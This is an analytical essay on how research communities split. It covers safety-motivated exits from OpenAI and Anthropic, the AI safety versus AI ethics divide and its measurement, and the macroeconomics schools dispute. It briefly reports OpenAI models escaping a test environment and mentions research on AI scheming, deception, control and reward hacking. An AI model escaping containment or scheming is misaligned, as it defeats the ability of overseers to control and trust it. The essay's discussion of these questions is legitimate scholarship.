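At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela, who oversaw its safety and policy teams, left with several colleagues. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Those who joined them included Chris Olah, who had led OpenAI's work on interpretability (the study of how models work internally); Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of the language model GPT-3; and Jack Clark, the policy director.

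Anthropic's founders are usually said to have left OpenAI because they thought it was not taking safety seriously enough. The journalist Keach Hagey found plenty of evidence for this, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*. She also describes years of friction between Dario Amodei and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. They disagreed about whether OpenAI might one day sell human-level AI to governments, an idea Amodei found completely unacceptable. Later they fought over control of the language models, and Amodei repeatedly felt overlooked, for example when he was left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. These explanations are hard to separate, because someone who distrusts a colleague's judgement about a dangerous technology has a reason to keep him away from it, and that looks much like a struggle for power.

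The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic were not simply more cautious than those who stayed. Before leaving, Amodei had pushed for OpenAI to scale up GPT-3 as fast as possible while holding back its release, when some colleagues wanted to go more gradually. Critics of Anthropic say its founders sped up AI development while at OpenAI and again by starting a competitor.

Most of OpenAI's official alignment team, which worked on getting AI systems to do what people intend, stayed after the split. Of its seven members, four were still at OpenAI a year or two later and none had gone to Anthropic. Its leader, Paul Christiano, had left to do his own research. But many other people who had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety worked as engineers or on policy, and a substantial number of them left. Whether OpenAI lost its safety researchers therefore depends on whether one counts only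 the alignment team or everyone who joined because of safety. OpenAI also hired replacements, including Jan Leike, who went on to lead its alignment work. Listing only the departures would make the loss look larger and more permanent than it was.

The public learned little from this exit when it happened, and details of the quarrel were still coming out more than five years later, but it had a much larger effect on research. The people who left built an organisation with its own money, models and safety teams, so they no longer had to win arguments inside OpenAI to pursue their ideas. The split also created a rivalry in which each company can point to the other as a reason to hurry. The Decoder reports that people at Anthropic compare OpenAI to the tobacco industry, and that sort of distrust makes an echo chamber. Still, the schism is far from complete, because researchers keep moving between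 the two companies and take what they know with them.

### The 2024 departures

Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, as did Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. They had led the Superalignment team together, which OpenAI had set up the year before to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) connects Sutskever's resignation to disputes over safety after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and soon reinstated him. Sutskever had been on that board, so he had already tried about the strongest form of voice an organisation allows. Leike wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

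OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team after both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. The research continued elsewhere, with Leike taking a similar role at Anthropic and Sutskever founding Safe Superintelligence. For the field, this was closer to a transfer than a loss, but OpenAI lost people who could object to its decisions before it made them.

In the same month, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, had refused to sign. After the report, Altman apologised and OpenAI released former employees from the promise.

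When a departing critic signs a non-disparagement agreement, the organisation loses the critic and outsiders don't hear the criticism, which is the main benefit they get from an exit. These agreements also make silence hard to interpret, since someone who left OpenAI in 2022 and said nothing may have had no complaint or may have signed one. Those who did speak had reason to think it could cost them a lot of money, which makes it more likely that they meant what they said, but not that they were right.

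### The resignations of 2026

Several people left AI companies in a single week in February 2026. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* presents them as people responsible for safety who were leaving over ethical concerns, but the details it reports are more mixed. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, published a two-page letter about "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI, and planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected to advertisements in ChatGPT, arguing that they would give the company strong incentives to break its own rules. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI, said friendly goodbyes, while Musk implied that he had pushed them out. With them gone, half of xAI's founders had left.

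Hitzig's article gave readers something specific to check later, namely whether the advertisements began to influence ChatGPT's answers. Sharma's letter described pressure "to set aside what matters most", which is much harder for outsiders to check. None of the four is known to have started a new safety programme as a result.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports Coxon's view that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they justified taking part in a race by believing that no rival would behave as responsibly.

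Anthropic lost one researcher, but what some who stayed then said was more unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. If he is right, Anthropic has not cooled as Yudkowsky's model would predict, and the people most worried about AI have kept senior posts, perhaps because the company attracts and promotes people who share that worry.

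Coxon's exit prompted others to speak, as exits had in East Germany. The public learned more from their statements than it could have from Coxon's alone, because a company can't dismiss the head of its own alignment team as easily as one unhappy former employee.

Politicians reacted within about two days. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites polling in which AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also backed finding ways to pace AI development. It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused, because more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter asking for ways to pace development in July, after OpenAI models had reportedly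 escaped from a test environment.

A backlash followed. Johnston collected over 10,000 posts attacking people who warn about AI, and found that accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political groups and the White House had written or spread many of them. He chose accounts because they promoted these attacks, so he could not estimate the industry's share of all criticism. Some of the most active critics had no known ties to the industry. The backlash matters to a small research community because it gives outsiders a reason to distrust anything safety researchers say, whatever their evidence.

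### Staying or leaving

People who stay at an AI company can object before it makes a decision, and they see results and plans that outsiders don't. Hubinger and Marks could speak with authority about Anthropic because they still worked there. Whoever replaces a worried researcher will probably be less worried, since people with strong doubts seldom apply. A researcher who resigns over a small matter also can't threaten to resign over a larger one later.

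This argument sets no point at which anyone should leave. Staff at every company can tell themselves that their replacements would be worse, and they may all end up working on something that each of them would rather stop. Their salaries and shares also give them a motive to find the argument convincing. A researcher could guard against this by writing down in advance what would make her resign and showing it to someone outside the company.

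Leaving can be a way to express disagreement if the person explains why, as the editors who resigned from *Climate Research* in 2003 did. A complaint is also more believable when the person gives up a good job to make it. People who leave together, as Anthropic's founders did, can continue work that their employer would not support.

A public exit seems to do the most good when the person knows something specific that outsiders can check, and when enough colleagues who share the concern remain to press it from inside. If those colleagues have all left too, the organisation may face more criticism from outside but have fewer people who would act on it. But someone who leaves to protect a minority research programme needs money and colleagues far more than an audience.

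### What publicity leaves out

An announcement's audience is a poor guide to how much an exit changed research.

| Who left | Reported views of the announcement | What the person did next |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei and colleagues, 2020 | No comparable figure | Founded Anthropic |
| Jan Leike, 2024 | 6.1 million | Continued alignment research at Anthropic |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours | Planned to study poetry |
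| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | 173 million by 25 September | Urged other researchers to speak out |

Lichtenberg notes that Coxon was repeating what more senior people had said several times since 2023. He suggests that the timing was different, because by September most Americans opposed the rapid building of data centres and were readier to hear bad news about AI. He also cites the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against the warning. The Associated Press report *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) put that audience at more than 100 million people overnight, and neither company had commented by then.

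One resignation is also weak evidence of how common a view is inside a large company. If each of a company's 2,000 researchers had a one in 1,000 chance of resigning publicly over safety in a given year, the chance of at least one such resignation would be 86%. If half as many researchers were worried enough to resign, the chance would still be 63%. Someone who had thought the two cases equally likely should think the more worried company only 58% likely after hearing of a resignation.

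People whose resignations make the news differ from those who leave quietly or stay. Some leave quietly because they have signed an agreement or want another job in a small field. Others leave because they find a company too cautious, so they have less reason to publish a warning. Many worried people stay. A historian who relied on famous resignations would overestimate how often people leave over a safety dispute and miss most of the arguments that people won while still at the company.

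Asking everyone is better. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. That survey covered the wider field, and although people could decline to answer, nobody had to resign or attract an audience to be counted. A company could survey its own staff every year, along with anyone who had left since the last survey. In such a survey of the nine researchers in the example above, the mean would have been 0.5 both before and after the exits.

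## The split between AI safety and AI ethics, and between AI safety and academia

Researchers who worry about AI are divided. Those in AI safety mostly ask whether people will be able to control very capable systems. Those in AI ethics mostly study what existing systems already do to people, such as discriminating against them or invading their privacy. Both camps think companies are developing AI with too little restraint, and Roytburg and Miller note the broad support for a 2023 call to pause research. They still argue with each other, and according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the arguments sometimes become personal and very public.

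### What each camp holds against the other

AI safety grew out of work by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who feared that a system much more capable than people might pursue a goal nobody intended. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author was Dario Amodei, turned this fear into technical problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not want. Another was how people can supervise work they can't easily check. If a single failure could end in extinction, preventing it seems more urgent than anything else. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) quote Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, saying that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter".

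AI ethics grew out of tests of systems already in use. Researchers found that face-analysis software made more mistakes with some groups than others, and that a health-care algorithm referred too few Black patients. A system can do what its designers asked and still cause this harm, because the data or the objective reflects an unjust society. People in AI ethics therefore ask whose values a system serves and who can challenge its decisions.

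Critics' main charge against AI safety is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Money, talent and public attention are limited, and the people who lose out are often those with the least power. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* discusses. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the charge into steps. In this account, talk of extinction increases hype and investment and makes technology executives more prominent, and these effects draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, and more hype need not mean less concern about discrimination. The step about executives is more plausible, since executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could well distract lawmakers.

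Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract the public. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while a control group read none. The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but there was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

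This is good evidence against the idea that a reader has a fixed amount of worry. But the charge was mainly about grants, jobs and legislation, which reading five headlines can't affect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the result doesn't show what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

In return, AI safety researchers mainly object that systemic critique is hard to turn into engineering. A programmer can't tell from a call for justice what to change in a model or how to test whether the change worked. This objection applies much more to some AI ethics research than to the rest. Silva and Oduro had a language model classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 4,226 that it classed as ethics, 65% were about fairness or privacy, and 69% used automated measurements, so most ethics research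 at these conferences is already technical. Papers on governance, participation and accountability appear mainly at the specialist ethics conferences.

Some members of each camp also give reasons to distrust the other camp altogether. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace much of AI safety's intellectual ancestry to eugenics, and Silva and Oduro build on their argument. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) mentions people who dismiss AI ethics as a community of "AI capability deniers". An intellectual history may be accurate and worth writing, but it can't show whether a particular experiment on a model was sound. If readers take it as a reason to disbelieve whatever AI safety researchers report, it works like the warnings about outsiders in Nguyen's echo chamber.

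### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the split in a December 2025 paper. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that contained a keyword from a list for safety or for ethics and that a language model judged to be mainly about one or the other. Their network of authors contains the 4,564 people who wrote at least two of these papers.

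In this network, 83.1% of co-authorships were between people in the same camp. The published figures imply that this share would have been about 51% if everyone had kept the same number of ties but chosen co-authors regardless of camp. Roytburg and Miller also compared the network with randomised versions and found that chance is very unlikely to explain the pattern.

The method itself creates some of the gap, however, because authors get their labels from their papers, and co-authors share a paper. Suppose two people have written two papers each, one of them together, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. Each author belongs to the camp that most of their papers fit, with another toss if they have one of each. They will belong to the same camp 62.5% of the time, even though neither cared what the other worked on. If they wrote both papers together, with a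 separate toss to settle each author's tie, they would match 75% of the time. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it breaks the link between a paper and its authors.

The network also shows how many steps separate two people, where each step is a co-authorship.

| Number of steps | Pairs of safety authors connected | Pairs of ethics authors connected | Cross-camp pairs connected |
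|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Up to 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Up to 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasise that only 16.9% of cross-camp pairs are within five steps, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels. But pairs of ethics authors are even less likely to be that close, and the average for pairs inside a camp is 19.3%, which is also below the shuffled figure. The shuffled pairs probably include more of the well-connected people who work on both subjects, in which case part of the shortfall has nothing to do with the divide. By seven steps, the difference between pairs inside a camp and pairs across camps could be due to chance.

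Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the camps depends on a few brokers. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, carry 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, but the top 1% still carry 52.9% when the labels are shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people write with a great many others, which is common in co-authorship networks. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share carried by the top 1% fell to zero, with or without shuffled labels.

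By the study's own labels, 27% of the authors in the network had written only safety papers, 22% had written only ethics papers, and 51% were "mixed", having written both. A safety-only author can't have written a paper with an ethics-only author, because that paper would have made at least one of them mixed. The co-authorships that cross the divide must therefore involve mixed authors, and the published percentages are consistent only if each of these authors was counted on one side. The headline figure of 83.1% therefore describes a network in which about half the authors had some claim to belong to both camps.

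The 51% figure probably overstates how many people work across the divide. Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by its keywords, and a single word from the other field's list was enough to make a paper mixed. "Copyright" and "misinformation" were on the ethics list, so a safety researcher who wrote one paper on how models memorise copyrighted text could be counted as a mixed author without ever talking to anyone in AI ethics.

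The boundary of the safety camp is just as uncertain. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers from Roytburg and Miller's study with their own collection. The two classifications agreed on 81% of the ethics papers but only 27% of the safety papers. Most of the remaining safety papers were about the reliability of ordinary models or about machine learning in general. Neither definition is the correct one, but many authors in Roytburg and Miller's safety camp may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers or taken a side in the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics.

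### Who reads whom

Co-authors usually need compatible methods, and often the same employer or supervisor, so a co-authorship network misses most of the reading and criticism between researchers. Fisher and Neyman criticized each other's work but would have looked completely separated in such a network. Two camps that examined each other's claims closely could look just as separated.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what AI safety and AI ethics papers say about each other's field. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 on AI safety, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. About 40% of the safety papers referred to AI ethics, and 25% of the ethics papers referred to AI safety. So some researchers in each field do read the other's work, although most of these references were brief.

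They then had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, score each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration. Engagement is how directly the paper deals with the other field's positions, and integration is how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. They counted scores of 3 and 4 as high, which gives four modes, one for each combination of high and low scores.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
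|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a "deliberate refusal to engage" with the tensions between the fields, but their scoring includes any paper that never mentions the other field. A proof about the privacy of training data might leave out the risk of losing control of AI because it isn't relevant. The 95.4% figure therefore shows that papers seldom discuss the divide, but not how many of their authors avoid the other field.

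The papers' subjects support this more innocent explanation. About 30% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning in AI, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. About 20% of the disengaged papers deal with protecting models from deliberate attack, but none of the bridging or confrontational papers do. Authors seem to discuss the other field mostly when their subject calls for it, for example when they ask whose values a model should learn.

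Open hostility was also rare. Only 32 papers were confrontational, and the share was higher among ethics papers (1.48%) than safety papers (0.34%). But conference papers are poor evidence of how much hostility there is, because authors and reviewers tend to remove insults. The study did not cover social media or forums such as LessWrong.

The language model's scores should be read with some caution. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked them by scoring 272 papers themselves. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for the agreement expected by chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is not very good. Where their scores differed from the model's, they then read its explanations and changed their own scores if they found them convincing. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher figures are not an independent check, because the model's explanations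 had influenced the scores it was compared with.

Their sample included all 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rarer modes, but only 100 of the roughly 3,364 it had called disengaged. Even if all 100 were labeled correctly, an error rate of 3% among the rest would be hard to rule out. That would add about 100 papers to the 163 now in the rarer modes. The share of disengaged papers would still be above 92%, so the main figure is fairly reliable, but the counts for the three rarer modes (32, 59 and 72) are much less reliable.

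### Whether two camps are too few

Both studies assume two camps, so neither could have found a third. Other writers think the assumption is wrong. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, call the division a false binary and warn that describing people this way can encourage us-against-them conflict. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) adds a third faction, people whose main interest is business revenue or national security. *Measuring the Machine* uses the two names "for the sake of convenience" and notes that some people treat alignment as a third camp. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices instead of two sides.

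Surveys of experts fit this view. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three risks that worried them most from a list of 24. Only 26.8% chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks. The centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%) came next. A respondent in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) thought people were wrong to expect a catastrophe from rogue AI instead of from slowly accumulating harm to society. That person shares AI safety's concern with catastrophe and AI ethics' view of where the harm comes from.

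If trust between researchers depended on many questions at once, as in Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations, their answers would tend to line up until an observer could guess the rest from one. Experts' worries about AI still look too scattered to fit that pattern. But people can form a camp without agreeing about everything. They may share funders, conferences and friends while disagreeing about which risk comes first, and those shared institutions may matter more than opinions in a co-authorship network.

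### AI safety's own institutions

By one measure, AI safety is part of academia. Silva and Oduro found that AI safety's share of papers at the ten conferences they studied rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook AI ethics. About 97% of the safety papers appeared at general conferences on machine learning or language processing, compared with 66% of ethics papers.

But the topics most closely associated with the AI safety community are almost missing from the main conference programmes. In six years, only 14 papers were mainly about scheming and deception by AI systems, and two were about control, which means keeping a system from doing harm even if it tries to. Adding papers on biological risks and tests for dangerous capabilities brings the total to 28 of 2,182 safety papers. Silva and Oduro did not count preprints and blog posts, where AI safety researchers often publish.

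Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that American federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so much of the money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into the area since January 2024, some of it through universities. Similar donors pay for training programmes such as MATS, which matches early-career researchers with mentors. Applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years. Many of the researchers, funders and company staff live and work near each other in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and some are friends, housemates or couples.

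Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, as the article discloses. Transformer has less reason to exaggerate the faults of the circle that funds it, so its criticism is somewhat more credible. But Coefficient Giving also paid for the *Shallow review*, so two of the most detailed descriptions of the field depend on one of its largest funders.

The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, requires new members to have "significant trust" from existing ones. They can earn it by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong, but the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. Unlike bans on LessWrong, which remove people who have annoyed someone, this rule excludes people by default. It probably saves readers a lot of time, but a professor who publishes only in journals must first win over people who may share the assumptions she wants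 to question. Until then, like the marginalised group in Wu's simulations, she can read what members write but can't reply there, so the members miss what she could tell them.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, explains that many views exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at laboratories and shared offices. An outsider would miss these views even after reading every AI safety paper.

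Companies hold back other results. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for anything unflattering, and that this influenced which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. This kind of separation comes from commercial interests and would exist even if every researcher got on well. It is also more dangerous than two camps simply not talking to each other, because selective publication can mislead outsiders in the same direction each time.

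### Why AI safety researchers work apart

AI safety's defenders reply that academia shut them out first. David Krueger, a professor of AI in Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to being wary of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A young researcher interested in alignment would have struggled to find a supervisor or a grant. Alignment researchers had their own money and forum, and the idea survived for a decade or more until computer science departments wanted to work on it. Egon Pearson and Neyman had done something similar when they founded a journal for methods that Karl Pearson disliked. Nobody can say whether alignment research would have survived without separate institutions, but this is the strongest argument from the field's history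 that separation can protect an idea.

The other defence is that academia is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he says is like three years elsewhere for work at the frontier of AI. Peer review in computer science also works badly, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. But researchers throughout machine learning avoid the delay by posting preprints, and they still submit many of the same papers to conferences. Slow reviewing therefore doesn't explain why a researcher would avoid the people who attend them.

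Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual places, and in 2023 reported three common answers: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, or they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. None of these reasons involves hostility from academics, so habit and convenience may now be enough to keep the two groups apart, whatever first separated them.

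### Rediscovery and groupthink

Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability don't engage with the academic literature, and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. One would expect this when fields separate. But Transformer's article doesn't name any rediscovered methods, so a reader can't tell how many there were or how much time anyone lost. Rediscovery can also provide useful independent confirmation. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure, and safety researchers find that a tool for detecting whether a model treats a sentence as true may only detect the word "not".

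The second charge is groupthink. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, a few funders have narrowed the range of ideas. But Hendrycks works in AI safety himself, and Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of this research, so people in the field can evidently still criticize a popular line of research and move away from it.

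A research team that Transformer quotes sees a similar danger in work on scheming. The team points to researchers who tried to teach apes language about 50 years ago and read too much into what the apes did. It also points out that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers reporting scheming, and that all of them belong to a close community that expects very powerful AI soon. Danchev and colleagues found that drug claims replicated less often when the supporting papers shared authors, which is a reason to take this concern seriously but not to reject any particular result. To justify rejecting a result, someone who expected to find no scheming would have to repeat the experiment.

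The clearest example of possible harm comes from the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. Several papers in Silva and Oduro's collection found that alignment training and methods for making language models less toxic can harm speakers of African American English. These are AI safety methods, but the papers presented the problem as one of ethics. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in its title or abstract, partly because Silva and Oduro's definitions put most work on bias in the ethics category. In a separate check of wording, they found that only three of 254 papers about race described the harm in the language of safety. Still, some of the findings appeared at language-processing conferences where safety researchers also publish, and the count can't show whether those researchers read them or changed their methods.

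Researchers have measured, imperfectly, how far apart the camps are, but have hardly measured how that distance affects their ideas. The easiest claim to test would be that AI safety researchers rediscover older academic work. Someone could take 100 interpretability methods from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, search for each in older academic papers, and record how many years earlier it had appeared. They would need to run the same search between two neighbouring academic fields for comparison, because academics also miss each other's work.

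## Economics: rival schools and the separation of dissenters

Economists have split twice, and one split went further than the other. Macroeconomists, who study recessions, inflation and growth, formed rival schools in the 1970s but kept publishing in the same journals. Heterodox economists, who reject much of what both schools assume, set up their own journals and associations.

### The attack on Keynesian models

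In 1936 John Maynard Keynes argued that an economy can stay depressed because people spend too little, and that governments should then spend more. By the 1960s his followers had turned his theory into systems of equations, which they fitted to past data and used to advise governments. The models included a trade-off between inflation and unemployment.

Robert Lucas of Chicago and Thomas Sargent of Minnesota thought these models were beyond repair. In a 1978 conference paper, published in edited form the next year as *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* (Lucas and Sargent 1979), they pointed out that the models of the late 1960s had predicted 4% unemployment in the United States if inflation ran at 4% a year. In the 1970s inflation passed 10%, and unemployment was the highest since the 1930s.

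Their explanation was that the equations described how people had behaved under old policies, and that people change their behaviour when policy changes. Suppose unemployment is 6% when inflation matches expectations, and falls by one point for each point of unexpected inflation. While people expect 2% inflation, a rise in inflation to 4% cuts unemployment to 4%. A modeller who fits equations to data from that period will conclude that a country can have 4% unemployment for as long as it accepts 4% inflation. But once people expect 4% inflation, unemployment returns to 6% while inflation stays at 4%.

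Lucas and Sargent wanted models in which markets clear and people make the best use of limited information. In their theory, producers sometimes mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in the price of their own product, so they produce more. Only unexpected price rises have this effect, so a predictable government policy can't raise output on average.

In "After Keynesian Macroeconomics", Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent called Keynesian predictions "wildly incorrect" and wrote of "sorting through the wreckage". At the conference where they presented the paper, the Keynesian Robert Solow said their vocabulary reminded him of Spiro Agnew, an American vice-president known for his insults, according to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. In a reminiscence quoted by the economics site Econlib, Sargent recalled that Benjamin Friedman, the paper's discussant, kept switching hats to make the audience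 laugh.

Lucas made a blunter claim in a 1979 talk to a management conference, which an alumni magazine printed the next year. He said that people at research seminars no longer took Keynesian theorising seriously, and that the audience "starts to whisper and giggle to one another". The Keynesian economist Paul Krugman later used the remark against him in a newspaper article, *How Did Economists Get It So Wrong?* (2009). The Chicago economist John Cochrane replied in *How did Paul Krugman get it so Wrong?* (2009) that it was a joke from a lunch talk. A joke in such a talk is weak evidence of what happened in seminars across the country. If the remark was accurate, though, students may have avoided Keynesian work for fear of ridicule, much as outsiders kept away from the subfields of famous biologists.

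### How the schools partly merged

The economist Robert Hall named the schools. Lucas, Sargent and their ally Robert Barro were "freshwater" economists because they worked at inland universities near the Great Lakes. The more Keynesian "saltwater" economists mostly worked near the coasts.

Saltwater economists adopted much of the freshwater method. In their New Keynesian models, people plan ahead and form rational expectations, as Lucas and Sargent wanted, but prices are "sticky", meaning firms change them only occasionally. So when spending falls, firms sell less and lay people off before prices adjust. Cochrane (2014), in *Lucas and Sargent revisited*, describes this as adding sticky prices to "all the other Lucas-Sargent ingredients". According to Noahpinion's *Thus passes Robert Lucas*, macroeconomics has remained largely Lucasian since, although most macroeconomists object to at least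 one of Lucas's main ideas.

This synthesis took most of its method from the freshwater school and kept the saltwater school's claim that a fall in demand can cause a recession. Lucas had said in his talk that one could not find a good economist under 40 who identified as a Keynesian. That soon looked premature, partly because Keynesians had secure posts at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley and could train students without approval from Chicago. They still had to answer freshwater criticism because both schools wanted to publish in the same journals.

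In 2008 the New Keynesian Olivier Blanchard wrote that there had been a "broad convergence of vision", but Krugman calls the years from 1985 to 2007 a "false peace". New Keynesians thought the Federal Reserve could deal with recessions by changing interest rates. Freshwater economists thought this did little good but also little harm. The two schools could therefore accept the same policy without agreeing on why recessions happen.

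### How far citations follow the split

In *Is Economics a House Divided?*, Önder and Terviö used citations to look for rival schools, without deciding beforehand who belonged to which. They used 97,526 articles published in 102 economics journals between 1990 and 2010. Each article counted as one unit, divided equally among the works it cited, so an MIT article that cited 20 works, four of them by Harvard authors, added 0.2 units to the flow from MIT to Harvard. They left out citations from a university to itself.

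For each pair of universities, they calculated how far the share of citations that the first gave the second exceeded the average share that the second received from everyone else. They then tried all 92,378 ways of dividing the top 20 universities into two groups of ten, and picked the one with the most excess citation inside the groups. The resulting groups resembled the familiar schools, with Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Berkeley in one and Chicago, Minnesota, Rochester and Carnegie Mellon in the other.

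Two universities in the same group exchanged an average of 13.67 units in each direction, 16% more than the 11.76 exchanged by two universities in different groups. A search for the strongest division will find a gap even in random data, so Önder and Terviö shuffled the deviations thousands of times and repeated the search. The best division of the shuffled data produced a gap of 16% or more in only 0.3% of cases.

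A gap of 16% is still small. Each university has nine partners in its own group and ten in the other, so if it had no preference, about 47% of its citations would stay inside the group. The two averages imply that about 51% did. Roytburg and Miller found a far wider gap among AI researchers, but they measured co-authorship, which is a much closer tie than citation. Önder and Terviö write that economics is "very far from having two isolated schools of thought", and one of the two other methods they tried showed no division among the top 20.

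Repeating the search within single fields gave very different results:

| Field | Extra citation inside groups | Level that 95% of shuffled networks stayed below |
|---|---|---|
| Econometrics | 40.8% | 14.0% |
| Macroeconomics | 32.6% | 11.5% |
| Public economics | 31.7% | 15.9% |
| Microeconomic theory | 13.8% | 10.8% |
| Finance | 2.8% | 10.2% |

In *Freshwater vs Saltwater divides macro but not finance*, himaginary (2013) reports that the blogger Noah Smith thinks finance is the least divided field because it has the best data. That is plausible, since good data should settle more arguments, but it doesn't explain why econometrics, which develops statistical methods, is the most divided field. The groups in econometrics are also different, with MIT and Harvard on opposite sides, and it is hard to see an ideological reason for them. Terviö had earlier found the overall division in a study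 of which universities hire each other's doctoral graduates, so some of the citation gap may come from economists citing their old teachers and colleagues.

The division weakened over time. Among the top 16 universities, the gap fell from 18.9% in the 1990s to 13.7% between 2001 and 2010, and Chicago came to cite saltwater authors relatively more than the average institution did. So the two schools were citing each other somewhat more in the years before their worst public quarrel.

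### The stimulus dispute

By the end of 2008, the Federal Reserve had cut interest rates to about zero and the recession was still getting worse. The incoming Obama administration planned to borrow and spend. In January 2009 Eugene Fama and Cochrane, both of Chicago, published essays against the plan. Critics accused them of reviving the "Treasury view", the British Treasury's argument against public works in the 1920s that public spending must displace an equal amount of private spending.

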